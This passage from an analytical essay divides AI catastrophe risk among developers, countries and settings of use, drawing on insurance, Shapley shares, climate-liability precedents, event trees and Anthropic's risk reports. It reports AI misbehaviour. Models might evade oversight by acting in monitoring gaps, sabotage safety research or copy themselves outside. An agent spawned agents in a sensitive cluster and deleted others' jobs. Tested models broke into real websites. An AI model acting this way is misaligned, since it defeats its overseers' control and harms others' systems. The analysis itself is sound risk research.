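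An insurer that cannot estimate the overlap can limit what each policy pays or exclude AI losses altogether. American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, which the Price-Anderson system covers instead. If insurers excluded AI losses and no such system existed, victims would depend on what the developer could pay.

Catastrophe bonds are another way to raise the money. Investors put up the full amount in advance and receive interest, but they lose some or all of their principal if a specified disaster happens. A separate bond for each AI developer would also produce a market estimate of that developer's risk. Suppose a disaster would wipe out the whole principal, and investors want two percentage points of extra interest for taking the risk, on top of their expected losses. A bond that paid three extra points would then imply a 1% yearly chance of disaster, and one that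 paid six would imply 4%.

The prices of such bonds would be more informative than those on Manifold, because investors would have real money at stake and would earn interest. But the bond's terms would need a rule for deciding whose system had caused the disaster, and the bond's price would depend on that rule as much as a prediction market's price does. Investors might also demand a higher return for taking on the risk of a disaster that was likely to bring down the stock market too, so a higher interest rate would not always mean that a developer was more dangerous.

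### Losses that no premium can cover

Insurance moves money from people who have escaped a disaster to people who have not, so it is useless against human extinction. A catastrophe bond would not help either, because its interest rate would include no charge for a loss for which nobody could collect payment.

Some disasters that people survive are uninsurable too. A loss can exceed all the capital that insurers and investors have set aside. A Fukushima-sized accident, for example, would exceed the American nuclear pool. If civilisation collapsed, the shares and bonds that insurers hold as capital would probably be worthless just when victims needed the money. Money also could not restore people's control of society if they permanently lost it to AI.

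A developer's premium could therefore reflect only its share of losses small enough for someone to pay. A company whose chatbot harmed thousands of customers might pay a far higher premium than a lab that kept a much more dangerous system in-house.

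## Dividing risk among states

Governments bear many of the losses that insurers cannot cover, and they have powers over AI that insurers lack. They can license developers, shut down data centres and block chip exports. A state may therefore add to the risk without building any AI.

A state may be home to the company that develops a dangerous system, the data centre that runs it or the people who use it. It may supply the chips, or its government may operate the system, for instance in the armed forces. It may also have had legal power over any of these activities and failed to use that power. A single catastrophe could involve a different state in each role.

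### Three countries and one model

Suppose a company from country X trains a model in a data centre in country Y, on chips from country Z, and the model has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. X could have refused the company a licence, Y could have closed the data centre, and Z could have blocked the export. Any one of these decisions would have reduced the risk to zero, so each country has a with-and-without share of 3 percentage points, and the three shares add up to 300% of the risk. Each country's Shapley share is 1 percentage point.

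These figures assume that nobody could have replaced any of the three countries. If country W would have hosted the training instead, Y's with-and-without share falls to zero, while X and Z keep 3 points each. The Shapley shares become 1.25 points each for X and Z and 0.25 each for Y and W. W's share equals Y's even though the training never took place in W. That would be absurd as a measure of blame, but W's willingness to host makes a ban in Y less effective.

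Chips are much harder to replace than data centre sites. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Without Taiwan, most of the risk from new AI systems would be absent until other countries could build equivalent factories, so Taiwan's with-and-without share of that risk is close to 100% until then.

### Company shares within country shares

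X's developer could also have prevented the catastrophe, so it too has a with-and-without share of 3 points. Adding the two shares would count the same risk twice, like adding the population of Paris to that of France.

A two-level split avoids the double counting by dividing the risk among states first, and then dividing each state's share among the companies there. If states X, Y and Z have one point each, X's point goes to the developer, Y's to the data-centre operator and Z's to the chipmaker. An analyst could also leave part of a state's point with its government if it failed to regulate, and the total would still be 3.

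Shapley shares depend on whether the analyst starts with states or companies, but outcome shares do not. In the first version of the three-lab race, for example, every lab's system has a 90% chance of causing disaster. Suppose that labs A and B are in one country and C is in another.

| Method | A | B | C | Country of A and B | Country of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome shares | 29.76 | 29.76 | 29.76 | 59.52 | 29.76 |
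| Shapley shares, labs only | 29.76 | 29.76 | 29.76 | 59.52 | 29.76 |
| Shapley shares, countries first | 25.92 | 25.92 | 37.44 | 51.84 | 37.44 |

In the last row, the country with two labs would pose a risk of 86.4% alone and would add 17.28 points if the other country were already in the race. The average is 51.84 points, which A and B split equally. C has a larger share than A or B, although the three labs are identical, because C has no compatriot to share with. This is the merger problem again, since grouping labs by country treats A and B as one party. C's government would have good reason to insist on outcome shares.

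Each company must also be assigned to a home country, and many projects involve several countries. Poleg, a writer who charts the computing power used to train notable models, divides a multinational model equally among the countries involved so that it counts only once. Equal division is easy to apply, but it gives a country that contributed two researchers the same share as one that contributed the data centre.

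### Computing power and models by country

A country's computing power is the most readily available proxy for its share of the risk. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The other 18% is in the rest of the world, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). The table compares this count with two others and shows China's share of a 10% aggregate risk under each, assuming that computing power is equally dangerous everywhere.

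| What is counted | United States | China | Everyone else | China's share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power added, 2022 to June 2026 | 72% | 10% | 18% | 1.0 points |
| Performance of AI supercomputers, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 1.5 points |
| Computing capacity in general, September 2026 | 46% | 21% | 33% | 2.1 points |

The supercomputer figures are from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The figures for overall computing capacity come from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, cited in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026). Wu's count is the least relevant to AI catastrophe because it doesn't separate the chips that train advanced models from other chips.

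All three counts go by where the computers are, which may not be where their users are. A Chinese developer can rent chips in another country through the cloud, and Epoch AI notes that US export controls generally permit this. Ownership can also be unclear. Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose ultimate owners may have ties to China, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade. Counting by owner gives China about 11%, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures computing power by the electricity it needs. But the database behind that figure, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, doesn't track who uses the chips.

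The ownership figures also leave out smuggled chips, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* acknowledges. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the computing power there. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, so omitting smuggled chips could understate China's share by 2 to 9 percentage points.

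The two countries look much more alike when their models are compared. According to the website *US vs China*, which draws on Stanford's index, the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models was 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. Yet Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. If a catastrophe requires only a model above some level of capability, the small gap in performance matters more than the large gaps in chips and revenue. The gap in chips matters more if the first decisive system determines the outcome and the developer with the most chips is most likely to build it.

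None of these figures measures how well a country regulates its developers. Two countries with equal computing power have equal shares even if one inspects every large training run and the other inspects none.

### A model trained on another country's model

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic had made similar accusations in February. If a Chinese model trained on an American model's outputs caused a catastrophe, each country could plausibly blame the other.

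Suppose a Chinese lab, D, can train its model on the outputs of either of two American labs, A and B, and chooses A. Distillation makes D's model more capable and raises its chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 2%. If we leave aside the risk from A's and B's own systems, the 2% divides as follows.

| Method | United States | China | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome share | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| With-and-without shares of the companies, added by country | 0 | 2 | 2 |
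| With-and-without shares of the countries | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Shapley shares of the companies, added by country | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Shapley shares, countries first | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

A can truthfully argue that its absence would have changed nothing, because D would have copied B instead. B can argue that D never used its model. Their government can't make either argument, because the risk would have been 1% if both labs had been absent. A rule that stops both American labs from being copied would halve the risk, but it would have no effect if it covered only one of them.

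The 1% figure for an undistilled model is the most open to dispute. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), reported that an American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If they are right, D's model might have had a 1.8% chance of causing a catastrophe even without distillation, and the with-and-without share of the United States would be only 0.2 percentage points.

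Distillation also leaves open which lab's mistake caused the harm. If D's model picked up a dangerous fault from A's, a safer model from A would have prevented the catastrophe, but if D removed the safeguards, it wouldn't have. The table would be the same in both cases, and also if A had invited D to use its outputs. Anyone investigating blame would have to consider all of these facts.

### Brazil's proposal

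Countries have argued for longer about their shares of responsibility for climate change than for any other joint harm. In 1997, during negotiations for the Kyoto Protocol, Brazil proposed a formula for dividing cuts in greenhouse gases among the industrialised countries (UNFCCC, 1997). The formula measured each country's responsibility by how much its emissions had raised the global temperature. Industrialised countries as a group would cut emissions to 30% below their 1990 level by 2020, and those responsible for more of the warming would make more of the cuts. A country that exceeded its limit would pay $3.33 for each unit of excess into a fund for developing countries.

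Brazil objected to comparing countries by their current emissions because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time. In the forecasts it used, developing countries would become as responsible as industrialised countries in 2037 if measured by annual emissions, but not until 2147 if measured by the warming they had caused.

The date from which emissions are counted can change a country's share of responsibility. In a hypothetical case, one country has emitted 10 units a year for a century, and another has emitted 20 units a year for only the last 20 years. Over the whole century, the first country is responsible for 1,000 of 1,400 units, or 71%. If counting starts 20 years ago, it is responsible for 200 of 600, or 33%.

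The Kyoto conference did not adopt the formula but asked for further study of the method. A Dutch research programme found that Brazil's original calculation overstated the industrialised countries' contribution, according to edie's *Climate proposal overestimates industrialised countries' contribution to CO2 increases*. A later UNFCCC report describes the expert meetings and comparison of climate models that followed. *Responsibility for Past and Future Global Warming* confirmed that counting emissions from an earlier date raises the industrialised countries' share.

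Researchers also disagreed about what to measure. *Calculating historical contributions to climate change* (Höhne and Blok, 2005) compared seven indicators, including current emissions, total emissions over time and the rise in temperature. Researchers who chose temperature still needed a rule for dividing the rise among countries, because the warming from an extra tonne of greenhouse gas depends on how much is already in the air. As a result, if each country's share is the warming that would be avoided by removing only its emissions, the shares do not quite add up to the total.

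Trudinger and Enting, in *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change*, tested seven such rules. They preferred a marginal method, which like the Euler rule looks at small changes in each country's emissions, and a time-sliced method, which works through the emissions period by period. The choice of rule typically changed a country's share by no more than a few percent, about a fifth of the variation from other choices, such as which climate model to use and which gases to count.

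The rule matters far more for AI, since C's share in the three-lab race ranges from −16.96 to 24 points depending on the rule, under the same assumptions. The other choices would matter too. In *Perspective Has a Strong Effect on the Calculation of Historical Contributions*, Skeie, Fuglestvedt and colleagues (2017) concluded that researchers should publish a range of results for each country instead of a single set. That advice applies at least as strongly to AI, where the inputs are guesses.

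### The damage from one company's fuel

Climate researchers have since extended the calculation from the warming a country causes to the damage a company causes. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated how much 111 producers of oil, gas, coal and other carbon-intensive products had cost the world economy through extreme heat between 1991 and 2020. They simulated the climate with all emissions, and again without those of one company. They then converted the difference in global temperature into hotter days in each region, and those into lost income.

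All 111 companies together had caused about $28 trillion in losses. The five largest contributors were Saudi Aramco at $2.05 trillion, Gazprom at $2.00 trillion, Chevron at $1.98 trillion, ExxonMobil at $1.91 trillion and BP at $1.45 trillion. These with-and-without shares add up to $9.39 trillion. When Callahan and Mankin removed the five companies together, the losses fell by about $9 trillion, so the separate figures overcount only slightly. In the first version of the three-lab race, by contrast, the labs' separate shares add up to less than a tenth of the joint risk.

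The uncertainty is still large, with Chevron's 90% range running from $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion. The estimates also depend on the start date. A company with 5% of global emissions since 1850 had caused $4.2 trillion in losses, compared with $2.5 trillion for one with 5% of emissions since 1990.

Callahan and Mankin also held the rest of the oil trade constant, which assumes that without Chevron, no other company would have sold that oil instead. If rivals had supplied half of it, Chevron's with-and-without share would be about $1 trillion. Callahan and Mankin's baseline makes sense for a court that wants to know what damage Chevron's fuel caused. A government deciding whether to close Chevron or an AI lab would need a baseline that includes what rivals would supply in its place.

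The companies' figures include emissions from customers who burn their fuel, so they overlap with national figures. Petrol that Chevron sells to an American driver counts towards both Chevron's emissions and those of the United States. Adding the two lists together would count such emissions twice, just as adding the developer's share of the risk to X's would count the same risk twice.

### A German court and a world court

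Saúl Luciano Lliuya owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a lake that a melting glacier is filling. He sued RWE, a German energy company, for a contribution to flood defences in proportion to its share of global emissions. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* notes that this share fell from 0.47% when the case began to 0.38% when it ended about ten years later. If the defences cost $4 million, RWE's bill would have dropped from $18,800 to $15,200 over that time.

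In May 2025 the higher regional court in Hamm dismissed the claim because Lliuya had not shown that a flood seriously threatened his house. RWE (2025) announced that the attempt to set a precedent had failed. But the German parliament's research service noted in *Haftung für globale Emissionen?* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025) that a German higher court had accepted for the first time that large emitters can be liable for damage abroad. The court considered RWE's share significant, whether it was 0.38% of industrial emissions or 0.24% of all carbon dioxide emissions, and held that Lliuya could sue RWE without suing every other emitter. According to the court's statement, quoted by SpaceDaily, a polluter that refuses to take preventive measures may have to pay "in proportion to their share of the emissions", even before anyone has spent money on defences.

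The parliamentary researchers' reading is more persuasive than RWE's, because the claim failed on the facts about one house. But other German courts do not have to follow the court's reasoning, and two had already rejected similar claims against companies that had broken no law.

Two months later the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, gave a non-binding advisory opinion on states' duties over climate change. It held that an injured state may bring a claim against any state whose wrongful act contributed to the damage, without bringing claims against the rest. This rejected some governments' argument that nobody could hold one state responsible for a harm with so many contributors. Courts would have to decide case by case how much each state owed.

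The opinion separates responsibility from compensation. A state is responsible if it breaches a duty, even if no damage can be traced to the breach. To obtain compensation, an injured state must also show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its own losses. Some states had argued that such a link was impossible to show for climate change, and others that courts should presume it. The court rejected both positions.

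Völkerrechtsblog's *On the Science-Coloured Glasses of the ICJ* explains that every tonne of emissions does harm in the scientific sense, but a state's legal wrong is its failure to meet an obligation. A large emitter could have taken every measure its duties required, while a small one had taken none. When private companies pollute, the state is responsible for its own failure to regulate them, not for their conduct. Applying this to AI would help separate companies' shares from countries', because the developer would be responsible for building a dangerous model and its government for allowing it to.

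### Why AI risk is harder to divide than emissions

The two courts could discuss shares of emissions because scientists can measure emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide also does the same harm whichever country it comes from, so climate researchers do not need a separate hazard rate for each emitter. Nobody has a comparable unit of AI risk. Counting chips is the nearest substitute, but the same chip may run a harmless model or one that could cause a catastrophe.

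The costs of different countries' emissions also nearly add up. In Callahan and Mankin's estimates, each extra percentage point of global emissions since 1850 costs about $834 billion, with little variation. One country's emissions do not stop another's from warming the planet. AI developers, however, affect one another's risk, so a country may reduce the total risk by having a careful lab or increase it by starting a race.

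Past contributions also count differently for AI than for climate change. Carbon dioxide emitted in 1900 still warms the planet, which is why Brazil wanted to include it. A scrapped chip poses no danger, though research from the same period may still shape every later model. In one dataset, China had about 40% of the world's AI supercomputer performance at the start of 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* warns that gaps in the data may have inflated this figure. Even if accurate, it would be a poor guide to China's share of the risk today.

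Climate researchers divide damage that has already happened and can check their models against measured temperatures, whereas a state's share of an AI catastrophe has to be forecast. The International Court of Justice's reasoning about duties would be easier to apply to AI than Brazil's formula, because a court can find that a state failed to regulate a reckless lab without knowing the size of the state's share. But the state must have had a duty to regulate the lab, and states have accepted far fewer duties over AI than over the climate.

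## Dividing risk among settings of use

A state that regulates AI has to choose which activities its rules cover. One model may run inside the company that built it, in tests, in a public product, in the control room of a power grid and in an army's targeting system. The developer may also publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. Safeguards and the people in charge differ from one setting to the next. A regulator who knows how the risk divides among settings can start with the riskiest one, even without knowing which company is most dangerous.

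### Event trees

The usual tool for this is an event tree, which branches wherever events could go one way or another. The probability of a path through the tree is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Adding up the paths that end in catastrophe gives the total:

risk = sum over settings of [P(system operates there) × P(dangerous action) × P(nobody stops it) × P(catastrophe follows)]

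The dangerous action may be the system's own or a user's. Here is a tree for one imaginary system, with invented numbers.

| Setting | Operates there | Dangerous action | Nobody stops it | Catastrophe follows | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | 100% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0.20% |
| Testing | 100% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Public products | 80% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.08% |
| Downloadable weights | 20% | 50% | 80% | 5% | 0.40% |
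| Critical infrastructure | 50% | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Government or military | 50% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 0.15% |

The risks sum to 0.98%. Downloadable weights account for 41% of that, although there is only a one-in-five chance that the developer publishes them. If it doesn't publish them, the total falls to 0.58%. If it does, the risk from downloadable weights rises to 2% and the total to 2.58%. The 0.4 points in the table are an average of these two cases, weighted by their probability, so they are a poor guide for a developer deciding whether to publish.

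Settings can also overlap. Suppose a model running inside the company copies its weights to outside computers and then shuts down a power grid. The catastrophe would begin in internal use and end in critical infrastructure, but it should count only once. The break-ins of 2026 likewise began in tests and ended in other organisations' systems. The table assigns each catastrophe to the setting where it began, which suits a regulator of AI companies. A regulator of power grids would probably prefer to count by where the damage occurs.

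### The biological-weapon estimate

Anthropic published an estimate with this structure in its February 2026 risk report. It wrote that a catastrophe from a novel biological or chemical weapon would require a well-resourced attempt to design one, success, and deliberate or accidental use. Anthropic called the whole sequence "highly unlikely" but gave no numbers. Its August report gave numbers for biological weapons, according to Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

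| Step | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| A given actor makes an attempt | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Someone uses the weapon within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| All three | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |

Success here means creating something much worse than COVID-19. Each step has at most a tenfold range, but their product has a 400-fold range. The product is also for a single actor, so the total depends on the number of actors. The next table shows the chance per decade that at least one actor completes all three steps, if the actors are independent. The middle column uses the midpoint of each range.

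| Number of actors | All low ends | Midpoints | All high ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.38% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 3.7% | 18% |

Mowshowitz reports totals between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which match the row for ten actors. Using geometric midpoints, which are natural for ranges this wide, would give 0.1% for ten actors instead of 0.38%.

Anthropic regards 1 in 50 as towards the high end of the estimates. The estimates for all three steps are unlikely to be at their high ends together if their errors are unrelated, but the errors may well be related, since anything that makes success easier also makes an attempt more attractive. Mowshowitz similarly argues that large states would try far more often than 10% of the time if they expected to succeed, and also considers 5–20% for use much too low. Raising the chance of an attempt from 10%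 to 50%, with the other steps at their high ends, increases the total for ten actors from 2% to 9.6%.

The number of actors can also change. Mowshowitz accepts that such an attack is unlikely while only a few well-resourced groups could attempt it, but he does not accept that it would stay unlikely if the resources required fell much further. More capable AI could therefore raise the risk by adding actors to the tree as well as by improving each actor's chances.

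None of these figures is AI's share of the risk, because some actors might succeed without AI. To find that share, an analyst has to calculate the tree twice, once with AI and once without, as Murray and colleagues did for cyberattacks. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes the same comparison for a different danger, an epidemic started by a lone attacker. Its six-parameter model starts with the number of people who have the resources and intent to attack and ends with the number of deaths. The estimates draw on case studies, a forecasting survey and interviews with biologists and biosecurity experts. In one scenario, AI raises the yearly risk from 0.15% to 1.0%, so AI's share is 0.85 percentage points.

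Over a decade, 1.0% a year compounds to 9.6%, well above Anthropic's high figure for ten actors. The two estimates are compatible, because an epidemic need not be worse than COVID-19 and a lone attacker is not a weapons programme. A full tree would need both branches, but neither would add much to a tree for extinction, since Anthropic considers it implausible that a pathogen alone would kill everyone.

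### Inside the company and in testing

The most capable systems may never leave the company that built them. Axios reports that Anthropic uses its unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding and agentic work, along with another model, Mythos 5. A post on LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), explains how the August report analyses the danger that such models act against their developer's intentions. Anthropic lists eight paths to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, hidden flaws planted in future models, and a model that copies itself to outside computers. For each type of misalignment, it then multiplies three terms:

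risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic rates most of these terms in words. It says that known misalignment does occur, but rates both the expected harm and the fraction that safeguards would miss as "low". It rates unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally as "very unlikely". These ratings can't be multiplied without assigning them numbers, and the result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. Two "low" terms multiply to 1% if "low" means 10%, but to 0.01% if it means 1%.

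Much of the argument also depends on one claim, that the models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight in secret. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. If a catastrophe takes three steps that each have a 10% chance, the risk is 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance that the model is good at hiding what it does, and each step then has a 50% chance, the total risk rises to 0.72%, and 87% of it comes from the unlikely case. An event tree that left out the model's ability to deceive would therefore omit most of the risk, even if its other numbers were correct.

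Anthropic's main reassurance about reversible harm is that a misaligned model would have to try many times, and the company would catch at least one attempt. One of its monitors samples a quarter of the potentially consequential actions by its most common coding agents. If a model made ten attempts at random, that monitor alone would miss all of them 5.6% of the time. But Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps in its monitoring. A model that acted only in those gaps would escape detection every time. In one incident, an employee whose AI use the company did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task, and the agent started other agents in a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic discovered this because the agent deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident.

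Anthropic considers the risk from misalignment lower when outside customers use its models than when it uses them itself, because customers' use is probably smaller in volume and more conservative. If that is right, a law that applies only when a company releases a model would miss the larger part of the misalignment risk. Anthropic does now review its models before wide internal use, and it first tried Model 2 in parts of the company with better controls.

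Testing is the only one of the six settings with anything like a measured rate. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and broke into real websites three times, or about once in 47,000. This rate measures how often access led to a break-in, but there are no data on how often a break-in would lead to a catastrophe.

### Public products and downloadable weights

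An event tree includes only the paths that somebody thought of. From May 2025, Anthropic ran filters meant to stop its most capable models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a channel that went without these filters for eleven months because its traffic was labeled "internal use". About 50,000 people working for an outside vendor used the channel. Someone drawing a tree in 2025 would probably have wrongly put these people either under internal use, with employees whom the company knew, or under public products, with working filters.

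A small gap of this kind can almost double the fraction of dangerous requests that get through. If filters stop 99% of the dangerous requests they check, but 1% of all dangerous requests arrive through a channel with no filters, that fraction rises from 1% to 1.99%. Paid contractors are presumably less likely than the public to make such requests. Anthropic reviewed the episode and still rates the biological risk as low. According to Mowshowitz, it is more worried that similar mistakes may exist elsewhere.

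Records of actual misuse are more useful for identifying branches than for estimating their shares of the risk. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons development and distillation. Only one case, of distillation, involved the company's most capable models, Fable and the Mythos class. This might be because the safeguards on those models work, fewer people had access to them, or their misuse is harder to detect. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so the number of cases of each kind would be a poor basis for estimating shares.

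Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer watch how people use the model, filter their requests or withdraw it, so in the invented tree the chance that nobody stops a dangerous action is 80% for downloadable weights. Training a model to be safe offers only limited protection. Anthropic removed some dangerous material from its training data, but thinks a sophisticated attacker with the weights might effectively undo this with further training.

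A company that keeps its weights private still has some risk on this branch, since someone could steal them. In February, Anthropic judged that theft would be difficult for most attackers, but this judgment did not cover sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers. A thief who posted the weights online would move the model to another row of the table without the developer's consent.

### Which causes forecasters expect

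The best recent forecasts for AI in general concern the smaller event, one that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave it a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, gave it 70%, and the public gave it 35%. Both the experts and the superforecasters thought that, if it happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. This implies a chance by that date of about 31% for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters.

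Forecasters most often expected the event to come from infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, followed by military systems, then transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. This ranking is useful to a regulator, but it isn't enough to divide the 62% among the causes. If every forecaster gave infrastructure a 30% chance of being the cause and four other causes 17.5% each, all of them would name infrastructure as the most likely cause, but it would account for less than a third of the risk.

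The institute did obtain a numerical division of risk between AI and everything else, for catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert attributes 67% of this century's risk to AI if AI progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Experts who attributed a large share to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war as mostly separate from AI. The two groups may disagree less about what will happen than about how to classify it, such as whether to attribute a pandemic to AI if the people who created it used a chatbot.

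### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts this way about 24 kinds of AI risk, in three rounds in late 2025. The table lists the five they judged most severe, with the estimated chance that each causes a catastrophe within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. The figures for weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power and false information come from Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*.

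| Risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% |
| Concentration of power | 18% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance and the rest more than 5%. These figures sum to at least 210%, so they are not shares of one total. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 89% if the risks were independent, but it could be as low as 21.5% if they overlapped completely.

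The true overlap is probably large. The researchers note that an AI that helped to make a biological weapon could belong under dangerous capabilities or weapons. Competition causes harm by making some other failure more likely, so it is not a separate branch. In an event tree it would come near the start of many paths, and adding it to the risks at their ends would count the same catastrophe twice.

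The study's threshold for catastrophe is also much lower than extinction, and the researchers acknowledge that some ways of reaching it may be worse than others. They describe the percentages as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

The experts chose information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. The forecasters emphasized infrastructure, but they were answering a different question. Vulnerability measures where harm occurs, much as marginal expected shortfall measures a bank's losses in a crisis without showing who caused the crisis. A bank could lose billions to an attack by an AI system it had never used.

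The experts considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable groups, and they assigned the most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study defines responsibility by who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. The experts did not estimate how often each actor would cause a catastrophe. A regulator may bear great responsibility for a risk without operating any AI, and two organisations can both be fully responsible for preventing the same accident. Dividing each rating by the sum of the ratings would therefore not give an actor's share of the probability.

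### The strike on Minab

A disputed case from the war in Iran shows how hard it is to divide responsibility within a single branch, even after the event. In the war, which began on 28 February 2026, the US military used Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, so the possible contributors include the model's developer, the company that built the model into its software, and the military that used it.

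Their accounts of the strike differ. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI (Newsweek, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

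All of these statements could be true. Software can work as its makers intended and still add to the danger by letting an army choose targets faster than people can check them. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average, although many people may have been checking at once.

In a hypothetical campaign with 1,000 targets, the records for 1% of them are out of date and reviewers miss a tenth of those errors, so the army should expect one mistaken strike. Without the software, it could have prepared only 100 targets in the same time, and the expected number would have been 0.1. The software's with-and-without share is therefore 0.9 of a strike, even though it never malfunctioned. More careful reviewers, who missed only 1% of the errors, would also have reduced the expected number by 0.9, and accurate records would have reduced it by 1. The three figures sum to 2.8 mistaken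 strikes, although only one was expected.

The model developer's share depends on what would have replaced its model. If another company's model would have done the same work, the share is zero. If no other model could have done it and the software was useless without a model, the developer's share is as large as the software's. Amodei's point about the final decision matters for blame but does not affect either figure.

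An investigation could find out which records were wrong, what the software displayed and how long anyone spent checking it. It would be harder to establish whether the army would have struck the school without AI. The answer also affects whether the strike counts as an AI-driven major harm. The strike killed more than twice the 50 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of a major harm, but the software's role is in dispute.

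## How being assigned a share changes behaviour

Dividing responsibility for a past event, such as the Minab strike, can settle who pays. When the risk lies in the future, dividing it may also change the risk, because a developer that has to pay for its share will try to make that share smaller, either by taking more care or by looking safer than it is. Much of what economists know about these responses comes from theories of teamwork and pollution and from data on banks, though a few recent models deal with AI directly.

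### Why sharing the bill weakens the reason for care

Suppose three AI developers each have to pay a third of any damage caused by any of their systems. One developer could take a precaution that costs 40 and reduces the expected damage by 100. The precaution is worthwhile overall, but it would reduce that developer's own expected payments by only 33, so the developer doesn't take it. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, the precaution would reduce its expected payments by the full 100, and it would take it.

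Changing the shares does not solve the problem. Suppose A, B and C can each take a precaution that costs 40 and reduces the damage by 100, and a regulator can see the total damage but not who was careful. Each developer takes its precaution only if doing so reduces its own payments by at least 40. The three reductions would have to total at least 120, but if payments always add up to the damage, they fall by only 100 in total for each precaution. With shares of 45%, 45% and 10%, A and B would take their precautions but C would not.

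Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed this problem for workers who share what they produce. At the ideal level of effort, the last bit of effort adds exactly as much to the team's output as the worker would have to be paid to make it. Each worker will make that effort only if slacking would reduce their own pay by the full value of the lost output. But this cannot be true for every worker if their pay always adds up to the output. Border (2004), in a set of lecture notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full proof that no sharing rule avoids this problem, including rules under which pay jumps at some level of output.

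The theorem applies when nobody can observe individual effort. If the regulator could see A's precaution, it could charge A 100 less for taking it, and the payments could still add up to the damage. Shares can therefore encourage care when they accurately reflect how careful each developer is, but not when they depend only on the number of chips or users, because a precaution doesn't change those numbers.

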